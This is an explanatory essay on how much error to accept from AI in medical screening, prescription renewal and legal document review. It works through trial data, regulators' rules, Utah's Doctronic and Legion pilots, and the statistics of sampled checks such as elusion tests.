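The argument from missed appointments conflicts somewhat with the argument from repeat screening. Patients who skip their yearly eye examination may also skip next year's photographs, especially if a negative result has reassured them. A missed case therefore harms these patients more than the FDA's reasoning implies.

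The break-even point depends heavily on the rare serious misses. Suppose a specialist charges $30 to look at a negative patient's photographs and would catch 80% of the missed cases, and that missing sight-threatening disease costs $20,000 on average while missing a milder case costs $200. If one missed case in 25 is sight-threatening, as in the trial, the average loss per missed case is $992, and the $30 reading prevents about $25 in losses on average. If two in 25 are, the reading prevents about $46. The trial included only 38 people with sight-threatening disease, too few to distinguish between these possibilities. On these assumptions, it established that the system was useful but not whether a specialist should also look at the negatives.

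IDx-DR can also return no result, which makes it safer but less useful. In the trial, this happened for 4% of patients because of poor images. *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* describes a group of 1,716 patients, of whom only 1,145 got a result. The system caught 90% of the cases among those 1,145, but only 53% of the cases in the whole group. The FDA's instructions require clinics to retest or refer any patient without a result, so not all of the other cases were missed. Even with those referrals, the system would have cut specialist examinations by 48%. It would have missed two severe cases, compared with four for an ophthalmologist who graded the same photographs.

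### Eight systems on the same London images

Newer systems can miss far fewer cases than IDx-DR did in its trial if their users accept more false alarms. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested eight commercial systems on 1.2 million images from about 200,000 screening visits in North East London (*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*). They invited 25 companies, including the maker of IDx-DR, which did not take part. Companies that expected poor results may have stayed away.

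The researchers compared the output of eight systems with the final human grade. The table shows four of those systems. A "referable" case is one serious enough to send to a hospital eye service.

| System | Referable cases missed | False alarms among other patients | Visits sent to a human grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 1.3% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 1.8% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| Remidio | 13.0% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
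| MONA | 15.8% | 13.5% | 22.8% |

England's screening programme expects human graders to have sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 80%. Of the eight systems, only Remidio's met both standards. The comparison puts the software at a disadvantage because it flags any sign of retinopathy for a person to look at. Many of its "false alarms" are therefore mild cases that don't need hospital care.

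About 12% of the visits involved a referable case. Per 1,000 visits, EyeArt would miss about two cases and MONA about 19, but EyeArt would send 257 more visits to human graders, or 15 extra readings for each extra case found. If a reading costs $10, the clinic pays about $150 for each extra case. When human graders are available at that price, missing 15% of cases is hard to justify, even though England's standard for human graders allows it.

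The systems did about as well as people at detecting the most dangerous disease. They flagged between 95.8% and 99.5% of proliferative cases, in which fragile new blood vessels grow in the eye. Human first graders correctly flagged 96.4% of active proliferative cases in a larger set of records from two London programmes. Rudnicka and colleagues also found that, among 18,887 referable cases with good eyesight, each system missed between five and 24 patients who went on to an urgent hospital referral.

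A clinic cannot safely assume that its results will match those from another clinic. Sensitivity for referable retinopathy was 100% in the MONA.health study mentioned above, in which a trained nurse took all the photographs, but 84% in a London study of software from the same company. The two studies used different cameras and may have used different software versions or settings. A clinic choosing software may also have a different setup from the one studied.

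Scotland and Portugal already use automated systems for the first reading, but the rest of the UK still uses people. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026), published in May, announced a consultation on new evidence but did not yet recommend automated grading. The committee's evidence review, *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), concluded that some systems are as accurate as human first graders. It found no UK studies of their value for money, and the foreign studies did not show how the systems would affect patients in Britain.

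The proposal before the committee would send every positive or unreadable image to a person, along with a random 10% of the negatives. In England, negatives from human first graders already get the same 10% check. The check would catch few of the missed cases, but the programme could use it to estimate how many there are. EyeArt missed about 440 referable cases in the London images, and a 10% sample of its negatives would contain about 44 of them, enough for a programme to notice if the number doubled.

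### Chest X-rays and mammograms

Most chest X-rays taken for screening are normal, so software that could safely clear the normal ones would save radiologists a lot of work. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 studies of such software and estimated that it missed 2.2% of abnormal X-rays. The share of cleared X-rays that were actually abnormal can also be calculated from the counts in the review.

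| People X-rayed | X-rays cleared by AI | Abnormal X-rays missed | Cleared X-rays that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population, Russia | 55% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 71% | 3.8% | 0.08% |
| General population, India | 99.8% | 33% | 0.10% |
| Hospital patients, Denmark | 9% | 0.9% | 7.7% |

In the three large screening studies, about one in 1,000 X-rays that the software cleared was abnormal, although the software missed almost no abnormal X-rays in one study and a third of them in another. The Indian software could miss a third and still give few false "normal" results because only 0.3% of the X-rays were abnormal. A program that called every X-ray normal would have been wrong only three times in 1,000. The software tested on Danish hospital patients caught over 99% of abnormal X-rays, but most of those patients had something wrong with them,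 so one in 13 of its "normal" results was false. Anyone who sets a limit on the share of abnormal X-rays missed therefore also needs to check the share of "normal" results that are false, and vice versa.

The Russian figures may be unreliable. Vasilev led both that study and the review. The review team calculated most studies' counts from published percentages and counted every X-ray that the software passed to a radiologist as truly abnormal. That would mean 45% of the people screened had an abnormality, whereas the review gives 1% to 20% as the usual range. If the true figure were 5%, the 290 missed X-rays would be 1% of abnormal cases instead of 0.1%.

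Radiologists also miss findings. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a study in which reviewers judged that 18.5% of AI-written chest X-ray reports and 17.8% of radiologists' reports had missed a finding. These rates are much higher than most of the miss rates in the table, partly because the reviewers counted any finding that a report left out, while the table counts only abnormal X-rays that the software classified as normal.

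A second reader matters more when a miss can kill within hours. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, AI systems working alone missed 4.1% of brain haemorrhages on emergency scans, while radiologists who could see the AI's results missed 1.1%. The radiologists also raised four false alarms, and the AI raised 293. Removing the radiologists would have almost quadrupled the misses, though the study doesn't show how they would have done without AI.

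In breast screening, the best evidence is for AI that works with radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide whether one radiologist or two should read each mammogram, so a person still read the low-risk ones (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that radiologists with AI in the trial found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual double reading, with the same share of false positives and 44% less reading work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which reviews studies up to 2025, concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist.

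Human readers are again far from perfect. The German screening programme, with two readers per mammogram, detected about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Some of the rest could not have shown on the images. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 cancers that Swiss women developed between screenings. Radiologists who reread the earlier mammograms found visible signs of 37 of the cancers (31%). They knew these women later had cancer, so a reader in ordinary screening would probably have spotted fewer.

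### How much error people accept from machines and doctors

A hospital in Copenhagen began using AI to diagnose arthritis in knee X-rays, and the software got the first patient wrong. The team were surprised by how sceptical they became. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that followed, which asked staff at a morning meeting of the radiology department what error rates they would accept on such X-rays. The average answers were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

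These averages come from 44 people in one department who knew AI well, and the question was about a condition that doesn't threaten life. The researchers excluded one person who would have accepted a 30% error rate from people and 80% from AI. Including that answer narrows the gap, with averages of about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI.

The software's error rate was far above the staff's limit for AI. In an earlier test, judged against experts' readings, the software had been wrong 13% of the time and human readers 10% to 14% of the time. Under that limit, the department would have had to reject software that performed about as well as its human readers. In practice, a radiologist or trained radiographer later read every X-ray.

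Other surveys also suggest that people want more from machines than from doctors. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64% of respondents wanted AI for disease screening to perform better than the average specialist, and 80% wanted this of AI that advises a specialist on a diagnosis. By the break-even formula, the standard should be lower for the advisory AI, because the specialist can catch its errors. But respondents may have thought that a specialist has little use for advice from a less skilled system. They may also have worried that good doctors would follow bad advice, as physicians did in the trials of wrong chatbot advice.

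There are reasonable arguments for a stricter standard. Most approved medical software stays fixed after approval, so it will make the same mistake on the same X-ray every time, in every hospital that uses it. A radiologist who keeps making the same mistake affects fewer patients and can learn from a colleague. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) adds that removing radiologists also removes the routine audits that would reveal mistakes, and that there is no agreed rule for who is responsible for an error when no doctor was involved.

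The main argument against holding machines to a stricter standard is that patients may be worse off while they wait for a machine that meets it. Nash and colleagues estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. Suppose radiologists miss 4% of abnormal X-rays and software misses 6%, but one abnormal X-ray in ten waits so long for a radiologist that the delay does as much harm as a miss. The radiologists' service then fails about 14% of these patients, more than twice as many as the software. Lenskjold and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't necessarily need a lower error rate than people if it keeps to a reasonable standard and helps understaffed departments. They also suspect that people forgive colleagues' errors partly because they like them, which doesn't help patients.

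The arguments for strictness seem to support monitoring more than a lower error limit. Software that repeats a mistake everywhere could meet a strict limit on average error and still fail one group of patients badly. Nash and colleagues suggest having people regularly read a random sample of cleared X-rays, which would be more likely to reveal such a failure.

Patients may not accept this reasoning. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology but only 5% supported letting it work alone.

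### What regulators require instead of a number

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a new category for software that diagnoses retinal disease, with requirements that later products must also meet. Manufacturers must measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values under realistic conditions, and report how uncertain the figures are. They must also test how much the results vary between operators and cameras, provide training, and define in advance how large a change to the software could affect its safety. The requirements set no minimum for any of the measurements, so later products do not have to meet the IDx-DR pass marks.

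The agency's guidance on clinical decision support software, which it revised in January 2026, explains which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. US law exempts some programs that advise health professionals, if the professional can independently review the basis for the advice and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify, so IDx-DR would need authorisation even if a doctor checked every result. For the programs that do qualify, the test is whether a professional *could* check the advice, not how often anyone does or how often the advice is wrong.

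British law is stricter about X-rays. According to Nash and colleagues, the rules on medical radiation require a person to sign off every report, so AI may not report even a normal chest X-ray alone, although Oxipit has a European safety certification for software that does so. Data protection law also gives patients a right to opt out of important decisions made by a machine alone, so a hospital would need human readers for those who opt out.

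The European Union's AI Act treats most AI in medical devices as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them, override them and stay alert to automation bias, but it does not require a person to check each medical result. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. The manufacturer must state the device's accuracy in the instructions for use. Neither article applies to medical devices yet. The Act originally set a start date of August 2027 for them, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028.

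## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

The FDA's rules for retinal software set no minimum accuracy, but Utah's March 2026 agreement with Legion Health, a company that uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions, includes minimum figures. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before the company can move on to checking only samples. An earlier agreement with another company, Doctronic, removes human review in similar stages but gives no figures.

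Normally only licensed professionals may authorise a renewal. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of such rules for a limited period while it collects data on the results. The period is 12 months in both agreements.

### How the AI handles a request

Doctronic and the state signed their contract in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the workflow:

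1. The patient proves their identity through an outside company and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software reads the name, drug and dose, then searches pharmacies' dispensing records for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a physician.
3. A chatbot asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
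4. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician, which the contract calls escalation.
5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. The AI may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. It can renew about 190 common drugs for conditions such as asthma, high blood pressure and depression, but not controlled substances or injections.

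Legion's limits are tighter. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026), Legion's AI can renew antidepressants and a few related drugs but not lithium, antipsychotics or anything that needs new blood tests or heart monitoring. It must escalate any case with signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy, severe side effects or worsening symptoms. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* adds that patients must be stable and not have been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year.

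These rules make unchecked use easier to justify. Leaving out dangerous drugs lowers the average loss from an error, and escalating doubtful cases lowers the error rate among the renewals the AI approves.

### Three phases of review

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review | Agreement Legion needs to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every case, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Over 98% |
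| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every case, afterwards | Over 99% |
| 3 | All later cases | A monthly sample (5–10% of renewals for Doctronic) | — |

Legion's figures come from a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's contract lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician, but it doesn't set the results the company must achieve. The state can therefore consider how serious each disagreement was, which a single percentage doesn't show. It can also decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results.

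Other accounts of Doctronic's phases differ from the contract, which counts 250 patients in total. A state spokesperson told MedPage Today, in an article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions of *each medication class*. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the same rule. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and women's health, so this rule would require at least 2,250 reviews before release.

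Under the contract, physicians review all 1,000 cases in phase two, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported in August 2026 that the company would sample 10% of them. The terms may have changed, since the contract lets the office's director amend them in writing.

### What a pass would show

To get more than 98% agreement on 250 requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements, because five would make exactly 98%. Four in 250 is 1.6%, but the true rate over many thousands of requests could be higher. If *p* is the true rate and *n* the number of cases, the chance of exactly *i* disagreements is

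C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases from *n*. This assumes that the cases are independent. Adding up the chances for zero, one, two, three and four disagreements gives the chance of passing.

A company that passes the 250-case test with four disagreements has shown, at 95% confidence, only that its true disagreement rate is below about 3.6%. At that rate, we would expect nine disagreements in 250 cases, and the chance of four or fewer is about 5%. A company can pass the 1,000-case test with nine disagreements, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%.

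The same formula gives the chance that a system passes each test:

| True disagreement rate | Passes the 250-case test | Passes the 1,000-case test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 4% | 3% | Almost never |

A system with a true error rate of 2%, which the 250-case test is meant to reject, would pass 44% of the time. If the company were allowed up to three attempts, the system would pass 82% of the time.

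The 1,000-case test would almost certainly stop this system, but only after up to about 20 disputed renewals had gone to pharmacies. The harm would depend on the drug and on how soon a physician reviewed the renewal. A physician who calls the next day can keep a patient from taking most of a 90-day supply of an unsuitable blood pressure drug, but the call may come too late for someone who has already taken two medicines that interact dangerously.

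To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%, the 250-case test could allow at most one disagreement. The IDx-DR trial took this stricter approach, requiring its researchers to rule out a sensitivity below 75% rather than just measure one above it. But a test that allowed one disagreement would also fail more than a third of systems with a true rate of 0.5%. Rejecting more bad systems without also rejecting more good ones requires a larger sample.

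### Doctronic's results

In May 2026 the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

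For 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows:

| AI's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Too cautious | 87 |

Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's standard. If escalations are included, the first physician agreed with 85% of all the AI's decisions. It makes sense to separate renewals from escalations, as the reporting rules in Doctronic's contract do, because an unnecessary escalation takes some of a physician's time, while a wrong renewal may injure someone.

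The 97% figure is weaker evidence than the 91%. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If each physician approved a random 91% of renewals, at least one of two would approve 99% of them, and both would approve 83%. The second physicians approved about two-thirds of the disputed renewals, well below 91%, so the first physicians' objections were probably not random, and many of the cases they questioned were more doubtful than the rest.

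The sample is also small. If the 9% came from 18 objections in 200 reviews, for example, the true rate could be between about 6% and 14%.

If the AI kept escalating 28% of requests in phase three, physicians would still handle 280 of every 1,000, plus a sample of 36 to 72 renewals. That would cut their caseload by about two-thirds. Doctronic has good reason to want this, since it charges about $4 for a renewal, according to Dinsmore, and $39 for a video visit with a physician.

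The company could save more by escalating fewer requests. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more requests after seeing which escalations were too cautious. The state said it was in no hurry to make that change. The extra approvals would be requests that the AI now escalates as doubtful, so the 91% agreement on its current approvals would not apply to them.

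### Why agreement is not accuracy

An agreement rate of 91% is compatible with very different error rates. Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 renewals and physicians question 90. Any of these could be true:

| Wrong renewals recommended | Wrong ones physicians question | Good ones physicians question | Wrong ones physicians approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 85 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 80 | 30 |
| 150 | 90 | 0 | 60 |

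The AI's error rate is 0.5% in the first row and 15% in the last. To tell these cases apart, the state would need to know how many errors the reviewers catch and how many good renewals they question.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. Their employer needs a high agreement rate to reach the next phase, though this may not have influenced their judgment. They also judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new medicine, or the patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, the physician might not know that anything was missing.

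A target for agreement can reward poor reviewing. A physician who approved every recommendation without reading it would give Legion a score of 100%. In the trials of wrong chatbot advice, physicians often followed a bad recommendation once they had seen it, so the score could be too high even if every physician reviewed honestly.

A better test would give independent physicians the patient's full medical record and have them decide whether to renew the prescription before they saw the AI's answer. The state could also plant some unsuitable renewals among the real ones to measure how many the reviewers notice. Utah has started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, describes part of the work as "third-party validation of reported data". Confirming the 91% figure would be useful, but the figure would still only measure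 how often reviewers agreed with the AI.

According to the slides, reviewers also agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That suggests the AI's decisions are not unusual, but people can also agree because they share a blind spot. When experts coded injuries for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, two of them agreed only about 70% of the time, so matching that rate would have been weak evidence that a program was accurate.

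The same problem affects a figure of 99.2% in Doctronic's proposal to the state. It comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, not renewals of long-term drugs, and measures how often the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's. The company's founders co-wrote the study. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so many of the matching plans must have followed from different diagnoses.

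### Rare serious harm

The disagreements in phase one seem to have been mostly minor. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disputed cases from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

A simple rule shows how much the absence of serious incidents can establish. If the true rate of some failure is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

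*p* = 3/*n*.

By the statistical *rule of three*, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or about one in 83, after 250 cases without a failure. The limit falls to 0.3% after 1,000 such cases, and to 0.24%, or about one in 417, if there are no failures in all 1,250 cases of the first two phases.

Harm that sends a patient to hospital in one of every 417 cases would be far too frequent for a service meant to handle routine renewals. If the true rate were one in 10,000, there would be an 88% chance of no serious injuries in the 1,250 cases, and it would take about 30,000 cases without one to show that the rate was no higher. This assumes that the company and the state hear of every injury, but a patient who has a stroke weeks after a renewal may never connect the two.

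The limit depends on which account of the phases is right. Finding no dangerous renewals in phase two would put it at 0.3% if physicians review all 1,000 cases, but at 3% if they review a 10% sample. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each class with the same result would give each class its own limit of 1.2%. With 250 patients spread over about 190 drugs, many drugs would come up once or not at all.

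Utah proposed restrictions on some of the riskiest drugs without waiting for data. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), issued on May 6, proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and similar drugs from the list the AI could renew. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the AI would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery before each renewal. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician, and patients would also need a visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results. Chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would require a recent blood test. The office had described the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the original list was evidently less cautious than that description implied.

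These changes are based on what doctors already know about the drugs, which is probably a better guide to rare harms than a few hundred reviewed cases.

A sample of ordinary patients also does not show what happens when someone tries to trick the system. Outside testers tried to trick it and found possible weaknesses. The office concluded that the safeguards greatly limited the risk to typical users and that the AI could not dispense controlled substances.

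Sampling in phase three is more useful for detecting common errors than rare ones. Suppose physicians check 100 renewals a month and raise an alarm if they find three or more wrong. If the error rate rose from 1% to 3%, they would have a 58% chance of noticing in the first month. If the rate stayed at 1%, they would raise a false alarm in about 8% of months. If one renewal in 10,000 were dangerous, the monthly sample would include a dangerous one about once every eight years.

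### The medical licensing board's objection

On April 20, 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic programme immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that review, patients can remain on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

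The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, so the programme already met the standard of care. Medical professionals had examined the proposal before launch and suggested many changes. The state also received monthly reports and could stop the programme at any time.

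The reply defends phase one fairly well, though physicians who review an AI's recommendation may be less careful than those who start without one. It does little to justify the later phases. The board is concerned about what happens when nobody reconsiders the treatment, and the physician review in phase one can't protect patients after that phase ends.

According to the office's May memo, covering clinicians often approve requests from a queue after only a limited look at recent test results, and pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone. This account of common practice may be accurate, as may the board's account of what a clinician should do at each renewal. But nobody has measured how often human renewals are wrong, and the office admits that national data on how carefully clinicians review them are limited. The state therefore can't say whether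 the AI is better or worse than the existing process. It could find out by having independent physicians judge a mixture of human and AI renewals without knowing which were which.

The memo also concedes that its comparison is imperfect. Emergency doctors often lack a patient's full record too, but they can examine the patient. With long-term illness, changes in kidney function or blood pressure matter most, and dispensing records don't show them. The office still recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their health records or have a free video visit. It argued that a strict requirement would add little safety because the drug list already left out the medicines for which full records matter most. It also argued that many other renewals rely on similarly limited information. It listed reduced access for patients without a regular doctor as one drawback of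 a requirement, and cited a figure of about 22% for adults in Utah with no primary care provider. The office also wanted the data that the programme would produce.

Delays in renewing prescriptions can also kill patients. The memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting prescriptions, including being unable to afford them.

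Responsibility for errors was another weak point. In a commentary cited by TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy professor, called the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a mistake injures someone. The company's terms of service said it could not be held liable for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office asked Doctronic to drop the malpractice clause and not to apply the cap to renewals. By the break-even formula, a company that pays at most $200 for a serious injury will stop paying for checks while the error rate is still much too high.

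The dispute has since become less hostile. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), the board ratified its letter unanimously on May 21 and agreed to meet the AI office about how to regulate such programmes. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in a June letter to push for strong safeguards and physician oversight. By August the board and the office had formed a joint working group.

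### New agreements since August 2026

In July, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). In August, Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase one, with physicians reviewing every case. On October 12, Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, still cited the May agreement rates of 91% and 97%, and warned that high agreement in review doesn't prove long-term safety.

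Utah has also approved other companies. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reported three new programmes on October 8, one each for prescription refills, pelvic floor therapy plans and acne treatment. In the acne programme, Nolla Health will use AI to write patients' first prescriptions, with three stages of physician review and prices from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

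Acne is less dangerous than many of the conditions on Doctronic's list, but a first prescription is a harder decision than a renewal. When Doctronic's AI renews a drug, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the treatment, and the patient can report how it went. Nolla's AI lacks that history, so even a very low error rate for renewals would be little help in predicting how often Nolla's first prescriptions will be wrong.

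## Legal work: sampled document review and checked citations

In the last stage of Utah's plan for prescription renewals, physicians check only a sample. Since 2012, American courts have let lawyers do the same when they search for evidence. Software sets aside documents as irrelevant, and lawyers read only a random sample of them to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. But lawyers must check every court decision they cite in a filing, however accurate the tool that found it.

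### Documents that no lawyer reads

In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that the other side has properly asked for, which lawyers call *responsive* documents. A large company may have millions of e-mails to search. In *technology-assisted review*, a program does most of the sorting:

1. Lawyers read some of the documents and mark each one as responsive or not.
2. The program learns from these examples and ranks the other documents by how likely they are to be responsive.
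3. Lawyers read from the top of the ranking, and in many systems the program keeps learning from their decisions.
4. When few new responsive documents turn up, the lawyers stop and set the rest aside unread.

*Recall*, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of all responsive documents that the process finds. *Precision* is the share of the selected documents that are responsive.

Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck wrote the first opinion approving the method in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, he wrote that it was "black letter law" that courts would permit a party to use the method. By then, according to Decover's *Case Law & Authority*, lawyers had moved from arguing about whether courts would allow it to how to design it.

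*Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* (2021) noted that no recognised body had set standards for the technology or certified any tools, so lawyers had no official pass mark to cite. In a 2012 Virginia case, Landow Aviation won approval for the method by arguing that it could find more than 75% of the relevant documents, while keyword searches would probably find only 20%. eDiscovery Today's *Validation Protocol in In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2025) describes a 2018 order as one of the most detailed protocols a court has endorsed. Under the order, recall of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but doesn't guarantee a pass, because it also matters which documents the review missed.

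A review process that misses a quarter of the relevant documents can still find more than people do. In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared technology-assisted review with human review on five search tasks. The technology-assisted teams found an average of 77% of the relevant documents, while people who read every document found 59% and selected far more irrelevant ones. Grossman and Cormack chose teams with strong results, so a typical program of the time would probably have done worse. Still, a court that insisted on human reading could not have expected reviewers to find nearly all the relevant documents.

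### The elusion test

Lawyers can't count the responsive documents in a pile they haven't read, so they estimate the number. In an *elusion test*, they read a random sample of the discarded documents and calculate the share that is responsive, called the *elusion rate*. According to the law firm Sidley, a special master appointed to manage the dispute in a 2023 patent case about neck-worn fans worked out an order that required one company to redo part of its production and run such a test.

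Suppose a company has 200,000 documents. Its software selects 40,000, of which 36,000 are responsive, and sets aside the other 160,000.

1. Lawyers read 1,600 random documents from the discarded pile and find 90 responsive ones.
2. The elusion rate is 90/1,600, or 5.6%.
3. If the same rate holds for the whole pile, the software missed about 9,000 responsive documents.
4. Recall is therefore 36,000/(36,000 + 9,000), or 80%.

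Allowing for chance in the sample, recall is probably between 77% and 83%. With *F* for the responsive documents found, *N* for the size of the discarded pile and *E* for the elusion rate, recall is

*F* / (*F* + *EN*).

Recall can be poor even when the elusion rate is low. If the software had found only 1,000 responsive documents and discarded 199,000, an elusion rate of 1% would mean that it had missed 1,990, about two-thirds of the total. Recall of 75% would require an elusion rate of at most 0.17%. To show this at 95% confidence, by the rule of three, the lawyers would have to read about 1,800 discarded documents and find none responsive. ACEDS's *There is no one-size-fits-all sample size appropriate for TAR validation* therefore recommends calculating the sample size from the target recall and the number of responsive documents found.

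A judge may have to decide how large the sample should be. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 dispute also summarised by Sidley, the plaintiffs wanted a margin of error of two percentage points at 98% confidence, and the defendants proposed five points at 95%. If the share being estimated is near one half, the plaintiffs' proposal requires a sample of about 3,400 documents and the defendants' fewer than 400.

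The test also depends on how well reviewers read the sample. If they noticed only 60% of the responsive documents in it, the true number in the example would be 150 instead of 90, and recall would be 71%. ACEDS's *The elusion illusion and the AI revolution* warns of bias among reviewers who know that the software has already rejected the documents they are reading. The order in the chicken case addressed this by mixing discarded documents with others without telling the reviewer which were which.

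### Language models that make the final decision

In the older systems, lawyers usually read the documents that the program ranked highly. A language model can decide on every document itself, following written instructions about what the case requires. Cameron (2026) wrote in *Comment* that, as of March 2026, no court had issued an opinion on this kind of review.

In July, a judge ruled on a dispute over AI document review in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, in which subscribers accused the company of monopolising a market. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, describe how LinkedIn ran 25 search strings over employees' files and then had a tool called Relativity aiR make the final decision on each document found. The company gave the tool no training examples, and people checked samples from each category. According to DLA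 Piper (2026), the plaintiffs didn't object to the tool itself but wanted LinkedIn to run it on all the files and disclose more about its results. The judge refused both requests.

The dispute over search strings matters because recall falls at each step. If the searches find 80% of the responsive documents and the AI finds 80% of those, overall recall is 64%. An elusion test on the AI's discarded pile alone would still put recall at 80%.

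The plaintiffs had also asked for elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking the AI. The judge held that they first had to point to a specific deficiency, and that the number of documents involved, about 204,000, was not one. Pointing to a deficiency is hard without an elusion estimate, which is one of the main ways to discover missing documents. They might still learn of a gap by other means, for example if a witness mentions an e-mail that the plaintiffs never received.

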